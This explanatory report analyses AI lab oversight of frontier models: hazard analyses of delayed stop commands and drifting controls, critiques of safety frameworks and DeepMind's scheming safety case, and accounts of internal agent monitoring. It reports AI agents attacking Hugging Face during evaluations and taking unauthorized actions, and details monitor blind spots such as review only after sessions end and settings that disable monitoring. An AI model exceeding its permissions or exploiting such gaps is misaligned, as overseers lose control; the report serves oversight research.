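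STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding ways a control action could be unsafe. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who controls whom, and then considers four possibilities for each action. The controller might fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. All of these can happen without a broken part. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration sets off the touchdown signal, and the computer turns off the thrusters in mid-air.

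An analyst using FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), developed by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, starts by assuming that nothing has failed, then studies how normal variation in several connected tasks could add up to an accident. For example, a vague instruction, a slow monitor and a tired reviewer are each unremarkable, but a harmful change may get through when all three coincide.

Researchers had already applied STPA to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted it to the development and use of AI systems, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) used it to analyze a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats for bomb threats.

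### Safeguards that do not match the model

In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Carlucci and colleagues list eight. In the fourth, H-4, the safeguards do not match the deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. A company can create this hazard without installing a new model, for example by letting an agent that used to work for ten minutes at a time run all night under the same safeguards.

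The analysis derives three constraints from H-4. First, safeguards must always match or exceed the model's capability and autonomy. Second, if they fall short, the company must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to work that the current safeguards can cover. Third, if a mismatch has led to losses, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, and repair the harm. The company may restart the model only after validating the safeguards against the capability the model showed.

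The first constraint is hard to check because capability and safeguards have no common scale. Engels and colleagues rated overseers and opponents on one scale, but only for particular games. A company could instead list what each safeguard assumes about the model, such as that its sessions last less than an hour or that it gives up when it meets a technical limit. It could then test every new model against that list. OpenAI's long-running model would have failed the test of the second assumption.

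OpenAI has since adopted a policy close to the first constraint. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates at each stage of development whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. In August, OpenAI had also taken a step similar to what the second constraint requires. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, restored a more limited way to run code, and kept many tasks on hold until it had upgraded their environments. But that restriction is closer to the third constraint because it followed an incident.

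### Who can restrict a model

Carlucci and colleagues used STECA and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published design. The documents are fairly detailed about monitors and access controls but much less so about who sets the rules for them, even though restricting a model requires someone with the authority to do it.

No one is named as responsible for four jobs: keeping the access policy up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model after deployment, and reporting incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires the risk assessments and the incident reports. Companies may well have people in all four jobs, but outsiders cannot check who they are or what information they receive.

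A related gap is that the documents describe how access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and containment work, but not who writes the rules these safeguards enforce. Suppose a company grants its agent one sensible permission a week. After a year the agent has 52 extra permissions, and reviewers who looked at each request separately may never have considered the whole set.

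Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety executive can authorize temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete. The documents name nobody who would withdraw a model already in use because confidence in it had dropped. The paper's claim that no named role can contract deployment slightly overstates this gap, because its own table gives the executive authority to restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling.

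The same table lists no source of information for the executive's decisions, which may be the more serious gap. An executive who can withdraw a model but never hears what the monitors find has little reason to use that power.

The results may already be out of date for some companies. Carlucci and colleagues did not include OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* in their sources. It was published in May 2026 and has a chapter on responsibility for managing risk. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI has not named the people who now decide whether a model has reached a critical threshold.

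### A correct stop command that arrives too late

One of the unsafe control actions in the STPA is a command from the safety team that stops the agent after it has produced harmful output. The command is correct and the agent obeys it, so a test of the stop button would find nothing wrong.

Suppose the software company's agent removes a login check by mistake. Under the delay assumed for the generic company, the monitor's alarms would take about thirty minutes to reach a person.

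| Time | Event | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent submits the change and starts its next task | |
| 10:10 | A colleague approves the change, and it goes live automatically | |
| 10:30 | The monitor's alarm reaches the safety team | The monitor reads work only after the agent has finished it |
| 10:45 | The engineer on duty opens the alarm | Other alarms are ahead of it |
| 10:50 | She recognizes the problem and asks to stop the agent | She needs time to read the log |
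| 11:10 | Her manager agrees | The procedure requires a second person |
| 11:11 | The stop command reaches the agent | |

The command arrives 71 minutes after the agent submitted the change and 61 minutes after it went live. It does not undo the damage, because the faulty code is now running elsewhere and someone has to reverse it. Carlucci and colleagues list all the main causes here: late feedback, a signal buried among other alarms, a slow procedure, and output that automated systems have already passed on.

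Fixing any one delay would not have saved the login check, because the change needs only ten minutes to go live. The command to stop the agent would still arrive after 51 minutes if the manager's approval were not required, and after 36 minutes if the queue were removed too. The company would do better to hold each change until the monitor has scored it. The alarm at 10:30 could then block the change, even if the engineer still took until 11:11 to stop the agent. However, a change that a colleague approved at 10:10 would have to wait another twenty minutes.

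This remedy follows from a different hazard, H-6, in which the agent works faster than its overseers can detect and stop a problem. Its constraints require slowing the agent or holding its output until oversight catches up. Carlucci and colleagues link the late stop command to H-4 but not to H-6, although H-6 describes it more directly. The link to H-4 makes sense when a faster model makes an old response time inadequate, since seventy-one minutes may have been enough for an agent that took all day to finish a change.

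OpenAI has shortened other parts of this loop. Help Net Security reports that its staff must pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within thirty minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the agent in the example would stop by 11:00 at the latest, and indecision would lead to a pause instead of more unsupervised work. OpenAI also built a central system that halts a model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. In the example, the faster halt would save less than half a minute. A monitor can also order the stop itself, which matters more because it would save the 40 minutes of waiting for people. Even then, the agent would not stop until twenty minutes after the faulty change went live.

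The STPA also covers the risks of automatic stopping. Halting an agent partway through an operation can leave a system half changed, and repeated false alarms can make staff slower to act on a real one.

The analysis identifies possible causes of delay but cannot show which adds the most. It has only three controllers (the safety team, the software engineer and the agent), so it treats the monitor, the queue and the manager as parts of the safety team. A company would have to model these separately and measure how long each takes.

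The list of causes also depends on the analysts. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that others could draw a different map from the same documents and find different hazards. They had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and had a second instance of the model group them into the 35 types in their table. They treat the result as a list of candidates, which seems right because a language model may miss some of the ways other language models cause trouble.

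### How working controls weaken over time

The FRAM analysis concerns a company whose controls all work at first. It divides the work into four activities (directing the agent, writing code, merging it into the codebase and monitoring) and two background conditions, the computing infrastructure and the company's policies. Policy settings affect all four activities at once. The decision to merge code draws on the engineer's endorsement, the agent's work, the review rules and, if it arrives in time, the monitor's score. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns by which such a stack could gradually stop providing protection.

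The first is correlated control drift, in which a company loosens several controls together. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the review requirements unchanged while the number of code changes grows. Each decision seems reasonable, but they all come from the same wish to work faster, fatigue with false alarms and growing trust in the agent. Drift is therefore a common cause of failure, even if the layers share no technology.

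Loosening several redundant layers together multiplies the damage. Suppose containment, monitoring and code review each independently miss 10% of harmful changes, so that one in 1,000 gets through all three. If the company loosens each layer until it misses 15%, about 3.4 in 1,000 get through. A 50% increase in each layer's miss rate therefore more than triples the number of harmful changes that get through. Yearly averages can understate this effect. If each layer misses 10% in the first half of the year and 20% in the second, its average miss rate is still 15%, but 4.5 in 1,000 harmful changes get through the stack because all three layers are weak at the same time.

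Deleting a monitoring rule because it has never caught anything is especially risky when the harm is rare. A rule against something that happens once every five years would have nothing to catch in about four out of five years.

Replacing the model can open a gap immediately, because the monitors' settings suit the old model and the new one behaves differently. Suppose the old agent set off an alarm in 1% of harmless sessions, while the new one, which works longer and uses more tools, does so in 5%. With 1,000 harmless sessions a day, the engineer gets 50 false alarms instead of 10, and reviewing them at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. Raising the alert threshold would reduce her workload, but nobody yet knows what scores the monitors give the new agent's harmful sessions. Under the second constraint of H-4, the company would give the new agent fewer permissions until it had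 that information.

A short review before deployment may not be enough to close the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Claude Mythos Preview model, but that the most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored use. Since people noticed that behavior, the case shows the limits of the review more than a failure of monitoring.

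The third pattern, codebase saturation, takes months. The agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent then reads it as background for its next task. Tests and documentation also increasingly reflect the agent's judgment. If the agent tends to leave out a certain check on incoming data, a reviewer may object at first, but after thousands of merged changes the omission looks like the company's normal style, and the agent's tests do not cover it. Carlucci and colleagues use a related hazard to derive the constraint that the company should set and maintain its safety tests independently of the system under test. That could mean a set of tests that the agent can neither write nor edit.

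The remaining pattern, which Carlucci and colleagues call rationale-anchored review, affects even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. The agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may look for confirmation of what the agent says it did. They don't measure how much this weakens review, but a company could do so by planting known faults and showing half its reviewers the explanation only after they give a first verdict on the code. Removing the explanation altogether would be a mistake, because reviewers also look for mismatches between what the agent says and what the code does.

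All four patterns remain hypotheses. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. They discarded two early ideas, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is not suited to analyzing an agent that works against its controls. All four patterns can arise without such an agent. A company worried about deliberate sabotage could not treat them as a complete list, though a saboteur would presumably benefit from the same weakened controls.

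### Measuring whether controls still work

A company can loosen its controls without changing its published safety framework, so neither the framework nor any score outsiders give it can reveal this drift. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose that developers regularly report figures on how their controls operate.

| Proposed figure | Change that would be a warning |
|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | More of the agent's work goes unmonitored |
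| Time from alert to intervention | Staff take longer to act |
| The agent's code changes relative to reviewers' capacity | Each reviewer has more to read |
| Quality of a sample of reviews | Reviewers miss more faults |
| Number and age of exceptions to permissions and containment | Temporary exceptions become permanent |

These figures would reveal much of the correlated drift, especially if several worsened together. They are less useful for detecting the other patterns. None directly measures how long monitors stay tuned to an old model, or how many of the company's tests the agent wrote. Sampled review quality might reveal anchoring, but only if whoever checks the sample has not already read the agent's explanation.

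The time from alert to intervention is also measured from too late a point. In the login example it is 41 minutes, from the alarm at 10:30 to the stop at 11:11, which leaves out the thirty minutes before the alarm. A company could therefore improve this figure even while its monitor became slower. Measuring from the harmful action would avoid this problem, though staff could often work out when that action happened only afterwards.

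Publishing all the details could help attackers, so Carlucci and colleagues recommend two levels of disclosure. The public would get combined or redacted figures, while a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would get the full data in confidence.

OpenAI has taken a step toward the second level. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that in November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, who can get access to its monitoring systems where an assessment requires it. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. A single assessment can find a weak control, but detecting correlated drift would require repeating the same measurements later.

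Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the hazards or the patterns, because public documents contain no figures for how often each occurs or how much harm it does. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident history, alarm volumes and review workload. If those records showed that most late stops came from waiting for a manager's approval, the company could change that procedure before paying for a faster monitor.

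## Reviews of safety frameworks and safety cases

An AI developer that wants its safeguards to keep up with its models has to decide in advance which test results will require which safeguards. Developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks. A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough. Outside reviewers of both kinds of document found that developers explain better how they will measure danger than how they will measure their safeguards.

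### From a test result to a safeguard

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, use two terms from risk management to describe how an evaluation threshold should work. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign that danger has risen, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as a monitor's miss rate. A framework sets a threshold for each, and when the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard must meet its own. A company that cannot meet the safeguard threshold should pause development or deployment until it can.

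Meta's framework contains a nearly complete pair of threshold and response. One of the outcomes Meta wants to prevent is an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. A warning sign is that a model can solve complex security exercises as reliably as a professional. The model reaches the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" such an attack. At the Critical level, Meta limits access to a small number of experts and commits to stopping development if its mitigations fail.

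Applying the pair takes a lot of judgment. Suppose a new model solves 70% of the exercises that professionals can solve. Meta's staff would have to decide whether that is reliable enough, and how many experts count as a small number. The word "uniquely" causes a bigger problem. If a competitor's model could already carry out the attack, Meta's model would not reach the threshold, however dangerous it was.

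*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the best existing one, the danger can more than double after eight models without any model crossing a threshold. Thresholds for cyberattacks also often don't specify whether the company is judging the model alone or together with its user, even though a model that barely helps a novice may help an expert a great deal.

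Numbers would let a company work out how strong its safety stack has to be:

highest acceptable miss rate = tolerated harms per year / harmful actions expected per year

Suppose the software company will accept one serious harm from its coding agent every hundred years, or 0.01 a year, and its tests suggest that the agent would take two seriously harmful actions a year. Its safety layers may then miss at most 0.5% of these actions. Containment that misses 5% and a second layer, made up of a monitor and an engineer who together miss 10%, would just meet this limit if the two layers fail independently. If tests of the next agent suggest 20 harmful actions a year, the limit falls to 0.05%. The company would then need another independent layer that misses no more than 10%, or it could give the new agent a tenth of the work.

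Stelling and colleagues found no framework that would support this calculation, because none states the risk a company will accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but does not say what probability of such a harm it would tolerate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers mostly use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical risk thresholds are normal.

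### What twelve frameworks commit to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries with decades of practice in managing risk, so low scores are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

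Some of the results bear directly on how thresholds and safeguards work together.

| Commitment | Best score | Companies at 10% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Test models at stated intervals | 100% (Anthropic) | 7 |
| Track outside changes that raise the risk | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 10 |
| Set numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% or lower | 12 |
| Show that the paired thresholds keep risk acceptable | 50% (Google DeepMind) | 6 |
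| Monitor whether safeguards still work | 43% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | 6 |
| Have outsiders repeat the tests of safeguards | 50% (Anthropic) | 10 |

No company commits to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as letting fewer than 1% of attempts to defeat them succeed. This makes it difficult to check later whether a safeguard has weakened. Suppose the coding agent's monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions when the company installs it and 20% a year later. A company that regularly tests only the agent would not detect this change.

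The score for monitoring safeguards covers the company's own checks, external vetting of its methods, and external replication of its tests. Anthropic's provision for its own checks was among the more concrete. For models that need its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk, and then review it regularly. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework listed the information the company would use, including misuse incidents, repeated tests and statistics on its monitoring. The next version replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring".

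The frameworks look better when reviewers only count commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that nine of twelve published policies include requirements for how often to test. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve frameworks 10% or less for testing frequency. METR checked only whether a policy had such a requirement, whereas Stelling and colleagues judged how specific and firm it was. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes turning the companies' differing language into numerical minimums, each with a list of the evidence an auditor would need.

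Some thresholds have become vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI research speeding up dangerously. The next version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". xAI removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft framework, and its Grok 4 model, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. A company may have good reasons for such changes, but unless it records them, outsiders cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments. Unpublished criteria have a similar problem. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, observe that criteria for an acceptable test result often sit in code comments or lab notebooks, where nobody manages them as formal specifications.

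The scores measure written commitments and are weak evidence of what companies do. A company with strong but undocumented safeguards would score badly, and one that set a clear threshold far too high could score well. The scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardized external audits to establish whether companies follow their frameworks.

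### A safety case that depends on oversight

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way when the company used it internally. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument. Its main steps are:

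1. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm covertly.
2. AI agents will face oversight that is at least as strong.
3. A misaligned model would therefore need the stealth of a top human, as well as basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of itself and its surroundings that it can use.
4. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these abilities.

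The stealth threshold in the third step depends on the oversight assumed in the first two. If reviewers are weaker than DeepMind assumes, a less stealthy model could get past them. DeepMind acknowledged that AI agents may act faster than people and have more opportunities to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind should either lower the stealth threshold or make a stronger case for its oversight.

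The adjustment could be large. Suppose reviewers miss 1% of harmful attempts by a model of ordinary stealth. If 1,000 copies of the model each make one attempt before anyone can react, and the outcomes are independent, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. To bring the chance of any success back to 1%, reviewers could miss only roughly one attempt in 100,000.

In the rating formula that Engels and colleagues used, the overseer's lead over the model would have to grow from about 800 points to 2,000. The company could gain the extra 1,200 points by improving its oversight, lowering the stealth it permits, or both. It could also run fewer copies at once. Nobody has rated real reviewers on such a scale, but the company cannot choose the stealth threshold without knowing how good its oversight is.

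DeepMind provided little evidence on that point. Its diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human employees, but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph arguing by analogy. They write that oversight is "assumed, not evidenced". The safety case does not specify who reviews the agent's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can shut it down. Barrett and colleagues ask for data on how reviewers and monitors perform in realistic conditions, and for evidence that the layers fail independently. DeepMind's own tests give some reason for concern, since models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

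Barrett and colleagues also cite disasters that ordinary oversight failed to prevent, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The case shows that one accepted change can do enormous damage without any stealth. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the update was an accident. Still, a saboteur whose change looked like an honest mistake might need much less stealth than the best humans are capable of.

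Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests in the fourth step check essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. They therefore provide far less independent evidence than nine different tests would. The tests in this step also mostly examine the model by itself, although memory, tools and information in its instructions could give the deployed system abilities that the model alone lacks.

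The pass rate for situational awareness may also be arbitrary. Barrett and colleagues suggest that it is too low but don't explain why. If it is the success rate at which a model counts as aware, setting it too high would be more dangerous than setting it too low. With a 50% cutoff, for example, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would not count as aware, yet it would succeed in about 100 of 1,000 suitable sessions.

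DeepMind's safety case requires a model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, so the two inabilities act as redundant layers. If each inability independently has a 90% chance of being real, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. Barrett and colleagues argue that each ability could be dangerous without the other. A stealthy model might find the information it needs in its instructions, and an aware model might persuade staff to relax their oversight. The safety case would then require both inabilities, and the probability that both are real is 81%.

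These criticisms weaken the safety case but do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. DeepMind had already identified several of the problems, and it is unclear whether the company used the case to approve deployment or published it as research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the stricter standard for deployment and had little contact with DeepMind. SaferAI was involved in both this review and the assessment of frameworks, so the two are not entirely independent.

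Time is an obstacle to such reviews. DeepMind limited its conclusion to immediate successors within four months, while six part-time reviewers needed three months for one round of criticism. A three-month review that began on the day of publication would have left one month to act on the results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do at their thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The version that Stelling and colleagues assessed described containment in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but did not fully describe the safeguards that would allow development to resume.

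Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after GPT-6 Astra neared the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI identified Astra as its first model at that level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities.

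Restricted access may well be sensible, since it reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. But it depends on the refusals and on the choice of testers, so OpenAI would need control indicators for both. Rewriting the rules while a model was approaching the threshold also made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the safeguards met a standard set in advance. However, OpenAI said in November that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

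Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can greatly help with weapons without helping anyone create a new kind. However, outsiders cannot tell how much more help would have changed Anthropic's decision.

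In February 2026, Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that had received the highest score. Stelling and colleagues note that the new version dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic explained its reasons at length. A company that pauses alone bears the whole burden and may lose ground to less careful competitors. Without the commitment, though, Anthropic no longer has to stop development when a safeguard falls short. When companies' standards depend on what their competitors do, each company's weaker safeguards can also lower the standard for the rest.

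*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, proposes applying such checks earlier. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misaligned behavior. A check at this point can catch a model that is already dangerous during training, whereas a threshold applied only before release would catch it too late.

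By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system controls as the model gains access. It also has teams of its strongest models test whether its containment holds. This test is a useful control indicator because it measures containment against the models that have to be contained. Requirements to extend monitoring as models become more capable follow the same logic.

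The November policy still leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion, because the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review whether the protections are sufficient. This discretion matters because the DeepMind case shows how easily a company's own argument can rest on oversight that nobody has measured.

### When nobody can read the threshold

An evaluation threshold is useful only while the test can show whether a model is above or below it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

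Suppose the software company requires stronger containment for any agent with a time horizon of 40 hours, about one working week. A result of "at least 16 hours" would not show whether a new agent has reached that threshold. Tests are less precise in this range when they contain too few hard enough tasks. If a test has only five very long tasks and an agent completes three, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

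The company can either assume that the agent has crossed the threshold or rely on other evidence. It can reasonably decide by comparing the cost of each mistake. Suppose stronger containment costs $2 million a month, and going without it would cost an expected $50 million a month if the agent has crossed the threshold. The company should assume a crossing whenever it thinks the probability is above 4%. When the possible harm is severe, even a fairly small probability is enough to justify that assumption.

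In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, according to the model's system card. This approach is easier when crossing a threshold means adding safeguards than when it means halting development. If every inconclusive result stopped a project, staff would be under strong pressure to find reassuring evidence. Always assuming that a model has crossed the threshold would also mean treating all later models alike, so the company would need another test to decide which of them require even stronger safeguards.

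Other evidence could include harder tests, trials with real users, records from monitored use, and extrapolation from earlier models. If time horizons double every four months, an agent with a time horizon of exactly 16 hours would have a successor at 40 hours in a little over five months. The company could use that estimate to judge roughly when the stronger containment should be ready, but not to determine the present agent's time horizon.

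Justifying weaker safeguards can take several reassuring results. Suppose the company starts with a 50% probability that the agent has crossed the threshold, and finds alternative tests that each flag 80% of agents above the threshold and 10% of those below it. The probability falls to 18% after one test raises no flag, 4.7% after two and 1.1% after three. The company would therefore need three clear results to get below 4%, and three would be enough only if the tests made independent errors. Three versions of the same test, like the nine similar ones in DeepMind's suite, could provide little more evidence than one.

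The company should therefore keep the stronger containment in place while it gathers this evidence. This also follows from hazard H-4 in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis, which requires a company to restrict a model when its safeguards fall short. The company should decide in advance which results would justify relaxing the restrictions, because otherwise it could keep testing until it got results it liked.

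More recently, OpenAI proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, as a risk indicator that does not depend on a supply of hard tasks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes OpenAI's plan for shared capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Each time a model was about to cross a threshold, companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, the required safeguards would center on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

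Perplexity is easier to measure than the ability to do a week's work, but it is a less direct measure of danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had learned to reason through much harder tasks. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The proposal therefore still relies heavily on the other evaluations, which can run out of hard tasks, as METR's did.

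## Monitoring of internal agents in practice

OpenAI's proposed thresholds would depend partly on how well people can monitor a model. The company has been monitoring the AI agents its staff use, and in 2026 it published several accounts of how it does this. The accounts give figures for how much activity the monitors examine and how quickly staff hear about a problem, but no detection rate.

### Coverage without a miss rate

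OpenAI described its first system in March. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model read both an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitor looked for behavior that conflicted with the user's intent or company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

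Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that monitoring covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor started only after a session had ended, and review came about 30 minutes later, so a harmful action could go unreviewed for much longer than 30 minutes. For example, if an agent works from 9:00 to 15:00 and makes a harmful change at 10:00, a review at 15:30 comes five and a half hours after the change, and a colleague may have merged the code by then.

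OpenAI could not confidently say how many cases the monitor missed. A company can check every alarm its monitor raises, but it learns of a miss only if the case comes to light another way, such as through an employee's complaint or because staff planted it as a test.

Anthropic also reviewed sessions after they ended, but people saw much less of the material. Automated stages filtered the activity down to about thirty summaries a week for staff to read, or six each working day. If the company's agents ran 50,000 sessions a week and each summary covered one session, people would see 0.06% of them. With six summaries a day, reviewers can study each one properly instead of skimming hundreds of alarms. But they rely almost entirely on the automated stages to pass on harmful sessions, and a summary may leave out an important detail.

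Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison in Spanish, adds details from Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic uses weaker models to monitor stronger ones. The company says that most high-risk internal use is visible to its monitors, but gives no percentage. It reviews only a random 0.2% of some traffic, including the traffic in which its models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity evaluations. At that rate, if 100 sessions were harmful, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them.

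METR reviewed the risk report in October and found that human review ran days late. It agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were strong. That reason will no longer apply once Anthropic has more capable models.

Google DeepMind's June plan for its own agents proposes measuring monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. These correspond to the three factors that determine the share of harms a monitor and its responders stop. A DeepMind prototype reviewed about a million coding tasks, and the company says most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal. Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

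### What outside reviewers found at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's monitoring from July 21 to August 11. They estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

The March figure of 99.9% may still have been accurate, because it covered coding traffic, while the reviewers counted agent traffic from the company's stronger models months later. A company can monitor nearly all of its coding sessions and still leave much of its other agent activity unmonitored. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no misalignment monitors were running during the evaluations in which OpenAI's agents began their July attack on the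 AI platform Hugging Face.

Between May and July, about 10% of eligible traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may also have gone unmonitored. If the same gap applied to all eligible traffic, the monitor would have examined between 68% and 85% of all traffic. In the earlier example, where a monitor flags 60% of harmful cases and an engineer responds in time to half the alarms, reducing coverage from 99.9% to 68% would cut the share of harms stopped from 30% to about 20%.

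The reviewers also found that the monitor started only when an agent returned control to its user, so a long run could go unreviewed while in progress. They identified two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents and a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. The reviewers demonstrated or inferred these possibilities, but their findings are not evidence that OpenAI's agents had used them.

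OpenAI first told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability in its production safeguards, but METR corrected its notice on October 29 because one fix was still under way. METR has not verified the other fixes. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Each group sent one researcher, and both assessed the system as it stood on or before July 21. Their findings are therefore good evidence about the earlier coverage figures but weak evidence about the system that replaced the one they assessed.

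### Four stages between an action and a person

OpenAI began expanding its monitoring while the review was in progress. By mid-August it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. Help Net Security reports that the system was meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, and that it added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

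The system that OpenAI described on October 29 uses few resources for its first check and more for the cases that look worse. NDTV Profit gives the fullest account of the system's four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Workloads that skip it |
|---|---|---|
| First screening | Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic |
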